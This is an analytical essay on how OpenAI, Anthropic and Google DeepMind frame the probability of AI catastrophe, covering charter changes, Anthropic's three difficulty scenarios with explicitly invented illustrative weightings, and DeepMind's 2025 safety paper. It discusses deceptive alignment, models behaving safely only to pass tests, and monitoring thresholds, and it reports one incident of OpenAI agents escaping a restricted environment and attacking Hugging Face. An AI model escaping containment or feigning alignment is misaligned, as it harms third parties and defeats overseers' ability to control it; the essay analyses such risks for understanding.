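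OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business, at least formally. The company announced this decision in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. How much that control matters depends on who sits on the boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the company published in October 2026, counted 11 directors on the foundation's board, of whom only two, Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, don't also sit on the board of the business. Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. The critics graded this as meeting the minimum requirements but not the intent. That seems fair, since the nonprofit can only "override any for-profit interests", as OpenAI put it in 2023, if its directors are willing to overrule a business that nearly all of them also direct. Elon Musk's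 lawsuit over the conversion was about charitable donations, and the judge stressed that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of AI", as Verfassungsblog (2026) noted.

### The missing word "safely"

The change to OpenAI's mission statement drew the most attention. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) explains that American charities must describe their mission on their yearly tax return, and that the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. OpenAI's 2023 return described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2024 return, which came out in November 2025, gives the mission in one sentence, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

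Ebrahim read this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits above safety. Gioino reported that the word "safely" had appeared in every earlier return, but in her own list of the texts it appears only in those for 2022 and 2023. Returns before 2022 used the phrase "safe AI technology" instead, so a reference to safety did disappear in 2024.

However, the new sentence repeats the 2018 Charter's mission sentence almost word for word, and that sentence didn't mention safety either. The Charter mentioned safety in the next line, where OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. So the loss of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about the danger than it did in 2018. The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more informative, because that phrase had been in every earlier tax filing and OpenAI dropped it as it was removing the cap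 on investors' profits.

### "Our principles"

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission sentence, the Charter's opposition to concentrated power and the policy of releasing models step by step. It also keeps a general duty to prevent "catastrophic harm", which it lists together with smaller local harms.

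OpenAI's five new principles leave out the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity, its worry about a race without time for precautions, and its promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. They also no longer use the word "existential". Desmarais (2026) wrote in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI may see it that way, but it never announced this. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, and in September Tech Trenches still treated the Charter's definition of AGI as current. However, OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published on 3 June, names the five new principles as the ones guiding its work. OpenAI seems not to have withdrawn the promise or repeated it.

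In the same text, Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not mention the most specific promise he was leaving out or explain why he omitted it.

A plausible explanation is that the perceived danger changed. In 2018 OpenAI feared a race, and its remedy was for one project to pull ahead with everyone's help. In April 2026 Altman feared that a few companies would control superintelligence, and his remedy was to spread the technology widely. According to Desmarais, Altman had written on his blog earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. Merging the strongest laboratories would concentrate power in the way he warned against. Someone who holds this view could reject the clause in good faith, but the view would also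 suit a company that no longer wanted to step aside.

The closest thing to a replacement for the Charter's 2018 clause is Altman's 2026 statement that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This implies that OpenAI might wait, and it is broader than the clause in one respect, because it can apply even when no rival is ahead. But Altman's "we expect" is a forecast rather than a promise like the Charter's "we commit", and his statement lacks the clause's rough number and named action.

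Such a period seemed to arrive within five months, when OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI and Anthropic had also discussed a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had collapsed at the contract stage.

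Altman's forecast was partly right. The companies talked, and OpenAI stopped some of its work, but even a modest plan to test products already on sale fell through. Competition law may be part of the reason, since rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. The Charter's clause could raise the same problem, because in it OpenAI promises to stop competing with another company.

According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, Altman described three possible outcomes to his staff in October: an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a single research consortium in which the leading laboratories would merge or pool their work, and one company that overpowers all the others, which he called terrible. The consortium most resembles the 2018 clause. Altman reportedly preferred the inspectorate,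 and added that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors.

### Promises about a more dangerous time

Scott Alexander criticized promises of this kind in his 2023 response to "Planning for AGI and beyond". He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The promise sounds wonderful, but the company would keep selling oil in the meantime and would itself decide when the threat had become real.

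OpenAI argued that releasing weak models early gives society time to adapt. Alexander replied that, in that case, it should wait after each release until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Each release also sped up the whole field, which left less time to solve the safety problems. He considered several better arguments for going fast now and slowing down later, and found that all of them depend on companies behaving well when they have the most to lose by doing so.

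He still welcomed the commitments, but asked OpenAI for firmer plans that would state what triggers them and what it would then do. He set himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had changed. By that date OpenAI had published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, whose triggers concern the abilities of OpenAI's own models and not the progress of a rival.

Events since then mostly support him. The stop-and-assist clause cost OpenAI nothing in 2018, when it had no shareholders, but honoring it now would be enormously expensive. That cost rises with the company's value, which is likely to be highest when AGI is near. OpenAI never defined what would trigger the clause and later stopped mentioning it.

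But Alexander's argument doesn't fit the profit cap, which put OpenAI at a disadvantage from the start because investors had to accept a limit on their gains. OpenAI gave up the cap once investors refused that limit. The clause, which imposed no immediate burden, stayed on the website. A promise that burdens a company now is better evidence of sincerity, but investors will also press the company to drop it.

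The September pause, when OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models, is the best evidence against him. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and Brockman dated 30 November 2026, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though outsiders can't easily check how large that cost was. The pause also followed a serious failure in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI became more careful when the danger was visible, as it had said it would, but it chose the timing and the measures at the time, without a trigger that anyone had seen in advance.

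The November statement contains the newest promise about the future. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and wanted companies to prove that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of thresholds. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. At the first threshold, companies would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

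This is the sort of measurable trigger Alexander asked for, but nobody has filled in the values. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI proposed the limits for the whole industry and did not offer to observe them alone. In 2018 it had promised to "stop competing" under certain conditions, but it now wrote that developers "must continue to compete" while they agree on common standards.

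Altman and Brockman added that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose control of the future because of it, and said every leading laboratory should make the same commitment. This is the only sentence in OpenAI's statements of principle that describes an outcome so bad that the company would give up its main goal to avoid it. No one can know beforehand that a system will escape control. If OpenAI's researchers thought a new model had a 5% chance of doing so, the company would still have to decide whether that was too high, and it has not published a limit.

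## Anthropic's three scenarios and the probabilities that would fit them

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three ways the world could turn out, depending on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and what the company would do in each. Anthropic published it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential. The scenarios give a reader most of what is needed to work out a probability of disaster, but the document doesn't say how likely each one is.

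Anthropic did give likelihoods in the post, but they are about AI progress. It expected AI to improve quickly, admitted that this picture might be "completely wrongheaded", and still called it "more likely than not". In a footnote it put the likelihood of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%, and explained why. Training GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and Anthropic expected another 1,000-fold increase over the next five years. Since each multiplication of computing power had brought a fairly steady gain in ability, the two increases can be compared on a logarithmic scale:

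log 1,000 / log 250 ≈ 1.25

The next jump would therefore be about a quarter larger than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That "feels to many of us" like enough for human-level performance on most tasks, though Anthropic conceded that this last step was intuition. So Anthropic published a rough probability for something that had never happened, but it gave none for the danger itself, writing only that if progress is rapid the risks "will be very significant".

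### The three scenarios

The scenarios differ in how hard it is to build broadly safe advanced AI, which Anthropic thought could be anything from very easy to impossible.

In the **optimistic** scenario, the safety methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient, and there is "very little chance" of a catastrophe caused by safety failures. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. Anthropic's safety research would then matter much less, and the company might help policymakers with the effects of AI on society instead.

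In the **intermediate** scenario, catastrophe is "a possible or even plausible outcome", but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would look for the risks, and develop and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. At the easier end of this scenario, improving methods like Constitutional AI would make a lot of progress. At the harder end, the best hope would be mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts.

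In the **pessimistic** scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people can't control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques fail and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. If the problem were only nearly unsolvable, Anthropic might instead push for more safety research and a halt to AI progress in the meantime.

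Anthropic didn't say how likely it thought each scenario was. It wrote that a wide range of scenarios was plausible, and that the signs of a pessimistic one might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should always act as though it may be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

This rule is stricter than OpenAI's because it requires Anthropic to have evidence before it relaxes, but not before it worries. But it is unclear what the rule requires Anthropic to do. If Anthropic knew it was in a pessimistic scenario, it would have to stop building very advanced AI. If it only may be in one, it has to do something less, and the post doesn't settle how much less. Anthropic did promise to publish commitments to build more capable models only if it could meet safety standards, and those commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy.

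*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's argument from November 2025 that Anthropic had committed itself to this caution and led investors and staff to believe it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that did, such as Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's own post offers an answer, which is that the most serious safety problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. That argument is reasonable in the intermediate scenario, but in the pessimistic one it means that researchers would have to build a dangerous system to learn whether it is dangerous.

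### From scenarios to a number

Anyone who has a weight for each scenario, and a chance of catastrophe within each, can work out a total probability with the same kind of sum as for Amodei's fork, now with three branches:

P(catastrophe) = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + w₃ × c₃

Here w is the weight of a scenario, c is the chance of catastrophe if that scenario is true, and the three weights add up to 100%. The people and numbers in the table below are invented, and neither Anthropic nor anyone who works there has endorsed them.

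| Invented reader | Weights: optimistic, intermediate, pessimistic | Chance of catastrophe within each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 70%, 28%, 2% | 1%, 10%, 50% | 4.5% |
| Worried | 40%, 50%, 10% | 1%, 20%, 80% | 18.4% |
| Alarmed | 20%, 50%, 30% | 1%, 30%, 90% | 42.2% |

For the worried reader, the sum is 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.184, or 18.4%, which is within the 10% to 25% range Dario Amodei has given. The hopeful reader's total is less than half the bottom of that range, and the alarmed reader's is well above the top.

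All three could agree with nearly everything in Anthropic's post, though the hopeful one might hesitate to call a scenario with a weight of 2% plausible. Readers therefore couldn't have worked out Amodei's estimate from the post, which is just as consistent with a figure a quarter of his or more than twice his.

The 1% for the optimistic scenario depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote only that a catastrophe *from safety failures* was very unlikely in that scenario. It still listed misuse and shifts in international power among the main risks, and wrote elsewhere in the post that the disruption from rapid AI progress could itself be catastrophic. Amodei's range includes misuse and conflict. If the hopeful reader counted those too and raised the 1% to 10%, the total would rise from 4.5% to 10.8%, which is inside Amodei's range, even though the reader's view of how hard AI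 safety is had not changed.

Companies could also fail to use a solution that exists. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine, then we likely still die* argues this and gives an off-the-cuff 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI in one of the more favourable cases.

### Whether anyone stops

It may seem odd that the hopeful reader puts the chance of catastrophe at only 50% in a world where AI safety is impossible. But an uncontrollable system can't hurt anyone if nobody builds it. The chance of catastrophe in the pessimistic scenario is really a product of two others:

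c₃ = (1 − s) × d

Here s is the chance that the world stops before it builds such systems, and d is the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. If d is 95%, c₃ is about 86% when s is 10% and under 10% when s is 90%. With the alarmed reader's other numbers unchanged, the total would be about 41% in the first case and 18% in the second.

The world would have to recognise the danger in time, and Anthropic wasn't confident that it would. It warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful systems. A model that passes very hard safety tests might be safe, or it might be acting safe only to pass them. Anthropic thought it was nearly impossible to tell which with most methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

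Then other companies and governments would have to act on the warning. Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, called the post "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk, partly because Anthropic didn't discuss how its actions would affect other labs or how it would deal with governments. He also objected that the post ignored the incentives Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would have to speed up. Leaving out other labs and governments is a serious gap, because Anthropic's entire plan in the pessimistic scenario is to persuade other people to stop. If it gives the warning and its rivals carry on, s is close to zero.

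Anthropic wrote that the problem in the intermediate scenario is solvable "with enough focused work", so the chance of catastrophe there also depends on what people do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%.

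### How Anthropic's staff have spread the odds

A reader on LessWrong asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who works on interpretability, said he wouldn't want to give an "official organizational probability distribution". He thought the staff's views averaged out to something close to a uniform prior, meaning roughly equal odds across the possibilities, because there was no real evidence yet to favour any of them. Some of his colleagues were very pessimistic and others were optimistic. He added that a roughly 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying".

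This is the nearest thing to a set of weights from Anthropic, although Olah was careful not to make it official. If each scenario gets a third and the chances within them are the worried reader's, the total is (1 + 20 + 80) / 3, or about 34%, which is higher than Amodei's range. To bring the total down to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the pessimistic scenario would have to fall from 80% to 54%. If d is still 95%, that would mean a 43% chance that the world stops in time. Olah may have meant equal odds along the whole range of difficulty rather than for each of the three scenarios. The weights would then depend on where the pessimistic part of the range begins.

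Olah later drew a chart of that range. It runs from trivial, through the difficulty of the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to that of P vs. NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and beyond. Evan Hubinger used the chart in an internal Anthropic document, which he adapted for the public in November 2025. In the public version, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) wrote that his view was still close to the one marked "Anthropic" on the chart. He thought that present models were pretty well aligned, but that the difficulty of alignment could very possibly be at the Apollo level, and that there hadn't been much evidence to rule this out.

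His reason is that researchers haven't reached the hard part yet. They can still read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, but they won't be able to do this reliably once a model is smarter than they are.

Hubinger also gave numbers, divided by cause rather than by scenario. In early 2024 he had described three ways in which training could produce a dangerously misaligned model:

- Training a model to predict large amounts of text could be enough by itself. He put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 5–10%.
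- Later training could accidentally bring out a harmful character that the model had learned to imitate. He gave this 10–15%.
- Training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, could reward them for gathering money and power. He gave this 20–25%.

If the three were independent, the chance of at least one being catastrophic would be between 32% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) and 43% (1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75). Hubinger didn't say that they were independent, or whether a "catastrophic problem" was one that people would fail to solve, so this range isn't his p(doom). By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate for the first to 1–5%, because larger models trained only to predict text had not become agents with goals of their own. He still considered the third the most worrying and thought it had hardly been tested.

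Two months later, Jan Leike (2026), another senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been so optimistic. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May. But Leike agreed with Hubinger about the limits of this evidence. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could understand what the models produced, and that aligning superintelligence was still unsolved.

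*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* gives at least a 60% chance that aligning superintelligence would be really hard, and gives 15% as a vaguely reasonable estimate of the chance that it would take a pause of 10 to 30 years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic reportedly agreed with the 15%. If that case were the pessimistic scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe, it would add 12 percentage points to the total risk. Giving the pessimistic scenario a probability of one third would add 27. People at Anthropic could therefore agree with the company's post on the three scenarios and still differ by 15 points on the total risk, because they give the pessimistic scenario different probabilities.

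### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic does not seem to have said in any later institutional document which scenario it thinks the world is in. Its 2026 risk reports are about particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, examines one threat at a time, such as sabotage by a model, and defends claims about how Anthropic's current models behave. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, covers a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after the update's date, Anthropic revised two passages to make clear that they concerned failures like those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

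The correction was honest, and it shows why these reports can't be taken as an answer. Anthropic's 2023 scenarios are about systems more capable than people. If the most pessimistic scenarios look like optimistic ones until such systems exist, we would expect a reassuring report on a weaker model in either case. Traders can bet on which scenario the company will eventually choose as its confident best guess, on Mantic's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, though only a handful have.

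### Whether the scenarios could be wrong

Because the three scenarios cover everything from making AI safe being very easy to it being impossible, no outcome could prove them wrong. A safe outcome would fit the optimistic scenario, and human extinction would probably fit the pessimistic one. Another LessWrong reader complained that this lets Anthropic justify building bigger models, because it can always answer an objection by pointing to a different scenario. The complaint has force because building quickly does little harm in the optimistic scenario but could be disastrous in the pessimistic one.

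The best reply to the charge that the scenarios are unfalsifiable is that they are a way to plan research, not a prediction. A doctor who lists three possible causes of a fever is deciding which tests to order, and the list is useful if the results change the treatment. Anthropic did describe research to find out which scenario is true, and Olah said there was no real evidence either way, which was a fair reason not to invent precise probabilities in 2023. Later evidence can also change the odds, as it did for Hubinger's first threat.

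Anthropic wrote that a failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of the pessimistic scenario, but did not say how severe the failure would have to be, or after how many attempts it would count. Hubinger wrote that deliberately training small misaligned models to study them was critical for producing evidence that the hard problems are real. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* asked whether such experiments could also show that the problems are not real, since a good experiment can give either answer.

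*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) makes the scale of difficulty more testable by measuring it in person-years of work. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about two centuries, and puts alignment somewhere between that and the Apollo programme, with perhaps 10–20% of the work done. These are guesses, but evidence could show them to be wrong. If researchers spent as much effort as Apollo took and were still no closer to solving alignment, that would show the problem was harder than the paper estimated.

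Stating a probability also lets others see when someone changes their mind. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. People could then ask him why. Anthropic's view may have changed as much since 2023, in either direction, without requiring any change to its post.

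## Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is a 145-page Google DeepMind paper whose thirty authors include Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. It cites Anthropic's range of scenarios to show how little anyone knows about the difficulty of aligning advanced AI, and concludes that developers should make conservative assumptions. Like Anthropic, it doesn't say how likely each scenario is. It gives no probability of disaster, but it has a rule for deciding which dangers to prepare for.

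### What counts as severe harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It sets no exact threshold. Existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" clearly count, but harms that already happen regularly do not. A self-driving car crash, for example, isn't severe because human drivers often cause fatal crashes. The paper leaves it to society, not Google DeepMind, to decide which harms in between are severe, "guided by its collective risk tolerance and conceptualisation of harm".

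Many harms fall in between. For example, the paper doesn't settle whether an AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would be severe, though such an attack would be well above the minimum in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and in California's law.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says of AGI that "we expect that it too could pose potential risk of severe harm". "Could", "potential" and "risk" each allow for the harm never happening, so the sentence fits almost any probability above zero. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, reported it more dramatically, writing that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity". Her sentence joins two separate passages. The paper uses "plausible" about the date of AGI and "permanently destroy humanity" to explain what an existential risk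 is. It is fair to read the paper as saying that AGI could do this, but it doesn't call that outcome plausible.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Shah and colleagues favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate" for most risks of a new technology. A company releases the technology in stages, watches for harm, and tightens its precautions in response. They argue that rules made too early can backfire, and point to airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

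The strategy of waiting for an incident fails if the first one could be one that humanity doesn't recover from. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trying it, so they ruled it out by calculation. AI developers are in a worse position, because those physicists had a theory to calculate with, while Google DeepMind concedes that the science of deep learning can't yet give theoretical guarantees about AI systems.

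Google DeepMind says that precautions against AI risks face an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Early precautions rest on little evidence and may turn out to be useless or harmful, but conclusive evidence may come too late. Google DeepMind proposes that developers start work on countermeasures now for risks where researchers can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise, and put off addressing other risks until more evidence is available.

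Google DeepMind includes cyberattacks among the risks to address now, because an AI model had already found at least one unknown vulnerability in real software. It also includes most dangers from AGI in this group, defining AGI as AI at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. It defers the risks from AI that rewrites its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the new risks that superintelligence would bring.

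Google DeepMind's plan postpones dealing with much of what Hubinger and Christiano fear most. The company argues that already aligned AI systems would help to align their more capable successors, and that researchers will see the postponed risks coming.

### The assumptions behind the plan

The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using the current approach, which combines learning and search with growing amounts of computing power and data.
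- AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive.
- Recursive self-improvement could make progress accelerate.
- Capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" is "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will be developed but finds it "plausible" that this will happen by 2030. Nolan's headline reported this as a prediction, but someone who gave it a 20% chance could also call it plausible. The paper gives no probability itself, but it reviews forecasts that include numbers. One researcher's median date for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution was 2052, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Surveys of AI researchers estimated when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and the date moved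 from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The paper doesn't choose among these forecasts, partly because an analysis of 95 older predictions had found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. It concludes that a developer should favour safety measures it could add quickly to present training methods.

The last assumption matters most because it makes deferral safe. If capabilities grow smoothly, a developer should notice a deferred danger approaching. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90% on a task in a single step, and both of its examples involved roughly ten times more training computation.

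But they assume smoothness relative to the inputs, not to the calendar, and AI that does research could make the inputs themselves explode. They illustrate this with a simple economic model. If A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then

dA/dt = k × A^γ, where γ = 1 + λ − β

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next enough that the growth rate keeps rising. Economists who estimated the ratio for computer chess got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly so in the statistical sense.

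Progress could therefore be smooth by the paper's measure and still leave people only weeks to react. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" acknowledges this and responds that AI would have to speed up safety research as well. It also acknowledges that nobody can predict whether safety research or capabilities research would gain more. If capabilities research gained more, the risks the paper defers could arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

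### Four areas of risk

The authors sort dangers by what causes them instead of by the kind of disaster, because the cause determines the remedy.

| Area | What goes wrong | An example | The authors' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately makes the AI cause harm | AI helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure | Focus on it |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend | AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Focus on it |
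| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | AI overloads a power line that needed maintenance | Leave it out as much less likely |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Humanity gradually hands political and economic control to AI | Leave it out because it needs new norms or institutions |

The last row makes the paper hard to compare with executives' figures. Amodei's 10% to 25% included conflicts that AI provokes and a society that can't cope, and many of those cases would be structural. Even if the paper gave a probability for everything it focuses on, that figure would cover less than his.

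The paper leaves out the risk of mistakes because it considers severe harm from them "significantly less likely" than from misuse or misalignment. Its greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a system has a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. Such a system may behave well during tests so that people trust it.

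Google DeepMind gives three conditions for this and describes in words how likely each one is. The system must be able to plan, which the company considers "very likely" as capabilities increase. Its training must reward some kind of misaligned behaviour, which the company considers common and hard to avoid. The system must also turn what it learned into an undesirable long-term goal, which the company rates as "very unlikely to plausible".

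All three conditions have to hold, so the combined probability can't be higher than that of the least likely one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first two have probabilities of 95% and 90%, and that "very unlikely to plausible" means 1% to 30%:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9%

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 26%

The paper's wording is consistent with both results, though the higher is thirty times the lower. Such caution is reasonable, because no one had yet seen a model acquire long-term goals in this way. Both results estimate only the chance that such a system arises. The chance of a catastrophe would also depend on whether other defences stopped it.

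### Where the rule still needs a number

Google DeepMind decides whether to prepare for a danger by asking how bad it would be and whether anyone can foresee the capabilities behind it. It doesn't ask how likely the disaster is, and it favours preparing for risks "even before they start to appear likely". Like OpenAI's policy of operating "as if these risks are existential", this rule lets people who disagree about the odds agree on a plan. Google DeepMind's rule is more informative because it also identifies which dangers to leave for later.

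The rule works well for research, which costs little compared with the possible loss, but less well for expensive decisions such as whether to hold back a valuable model. The paper calls for developers to justify each release with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence. For misuse, the safety case would show that the risk is "tolerably low". The paper also calls for careful cost-benefit analysis wherever precautions would limit the benefits of AGI, and says that giving up those benefits would "require significant evidence".

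Both principles apply to holding back a model because it might cause severe harm. The paper's case for precaution implies that developers can't wait for conclusive evidence, but its view of the benefits implies that they need a lot of evidence before holding a model back. Cost-benefit analysis could settle the matter, but it requires at least a rough probability of the harm, which the paper says is missing. Testers who attack a model can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from it, but relating that difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

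### If nobody sets the tolerance

There is a good argument for letting society decide how much risk is acceptable, because everyone would bear the risk and the companies profit from taking it. Other industries, such as aviation, work this way. Regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers must show that their designs meet that limit.

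AI has no accepted figure for a tolerable probability of catastrophe. California's law defines which harms count as catastrophic for its own purposes but does not set an acceptable probability for them. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls governance "equally if not more important" than technical work but leaves it out of scope.

A company that releases a model has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, even if it never wrote down a limit. Declining to choose a figure therefore leaves the decision with the company and makes it harder for outsiders to challenge.

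The least cautious company has the most influence on everyone's risk. If five developers each accept a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 4.9%. If one of them accepts 10% instead, the combined risk is about 13.5%, and the other four can do little about it. Google DeepMind has written that restraint by some developers may not accomplish very much if another races ahead.

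In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded watchdog for Wall Street. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the leading laboratories would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Semafor reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Such a body could set a risk tolerance, though someone would still have to define which risks count as major. Hassabis made the proposal in an essay on X, so it is his own position and not clearly Google's.

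### Whether Google promised anything

There is more reason to treat the 2025 paper as Google's position than most research papers. It sets out what it calls "Google DeepMind's approach", and a Google spokesperson called it "our position paper" when Nolan asked about it. But the paper also describes itself as exploratory, as a research agenda, and as "a roadmap rather than a solution".

Four of the researchers who wrote the paper introduced it on Google DeepMind's website in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that, with a technology this powerful, "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". This is much stricter than the paper, which recommends waiting to observe most kinds of harm before addressing them. Taken literally, it would rule out releasing almost any AI product. A day later, Google (2025) published a shorter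 announcement that reused much of the text but changed the end of that sentence to ask only that the technology "is developed responsibly".

Legg said that AGI "can and should be regulated", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, whereas the paper calls for consensus on standards and best practices. He also said that no single step would make everything fine.

None of these statements commits Google to a specific action. The paper describes aims, without deadlines or any condition under which Google would stop developing a model. It comes closest in its summary of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a separate document. Legg's AGI Safety Council, an internal group, makes recommendations. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) nevertheless called the paper "one of the clearest commitments yet" from the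 company on AGI safety. The paper explains the company's thinking clearly, but Google DeepMind could drop half of the research without breaking any commitment in it.

### What Google DeepMind has said since

Apart from its safety framework, Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published an institutional statement on catastrophic risk since its 2025 paper. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs its research and Gemini development, according to The Decoder. Hassabis still advises the company's leaders and works with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on AGI strategy, 9to5Google (2026) reported.

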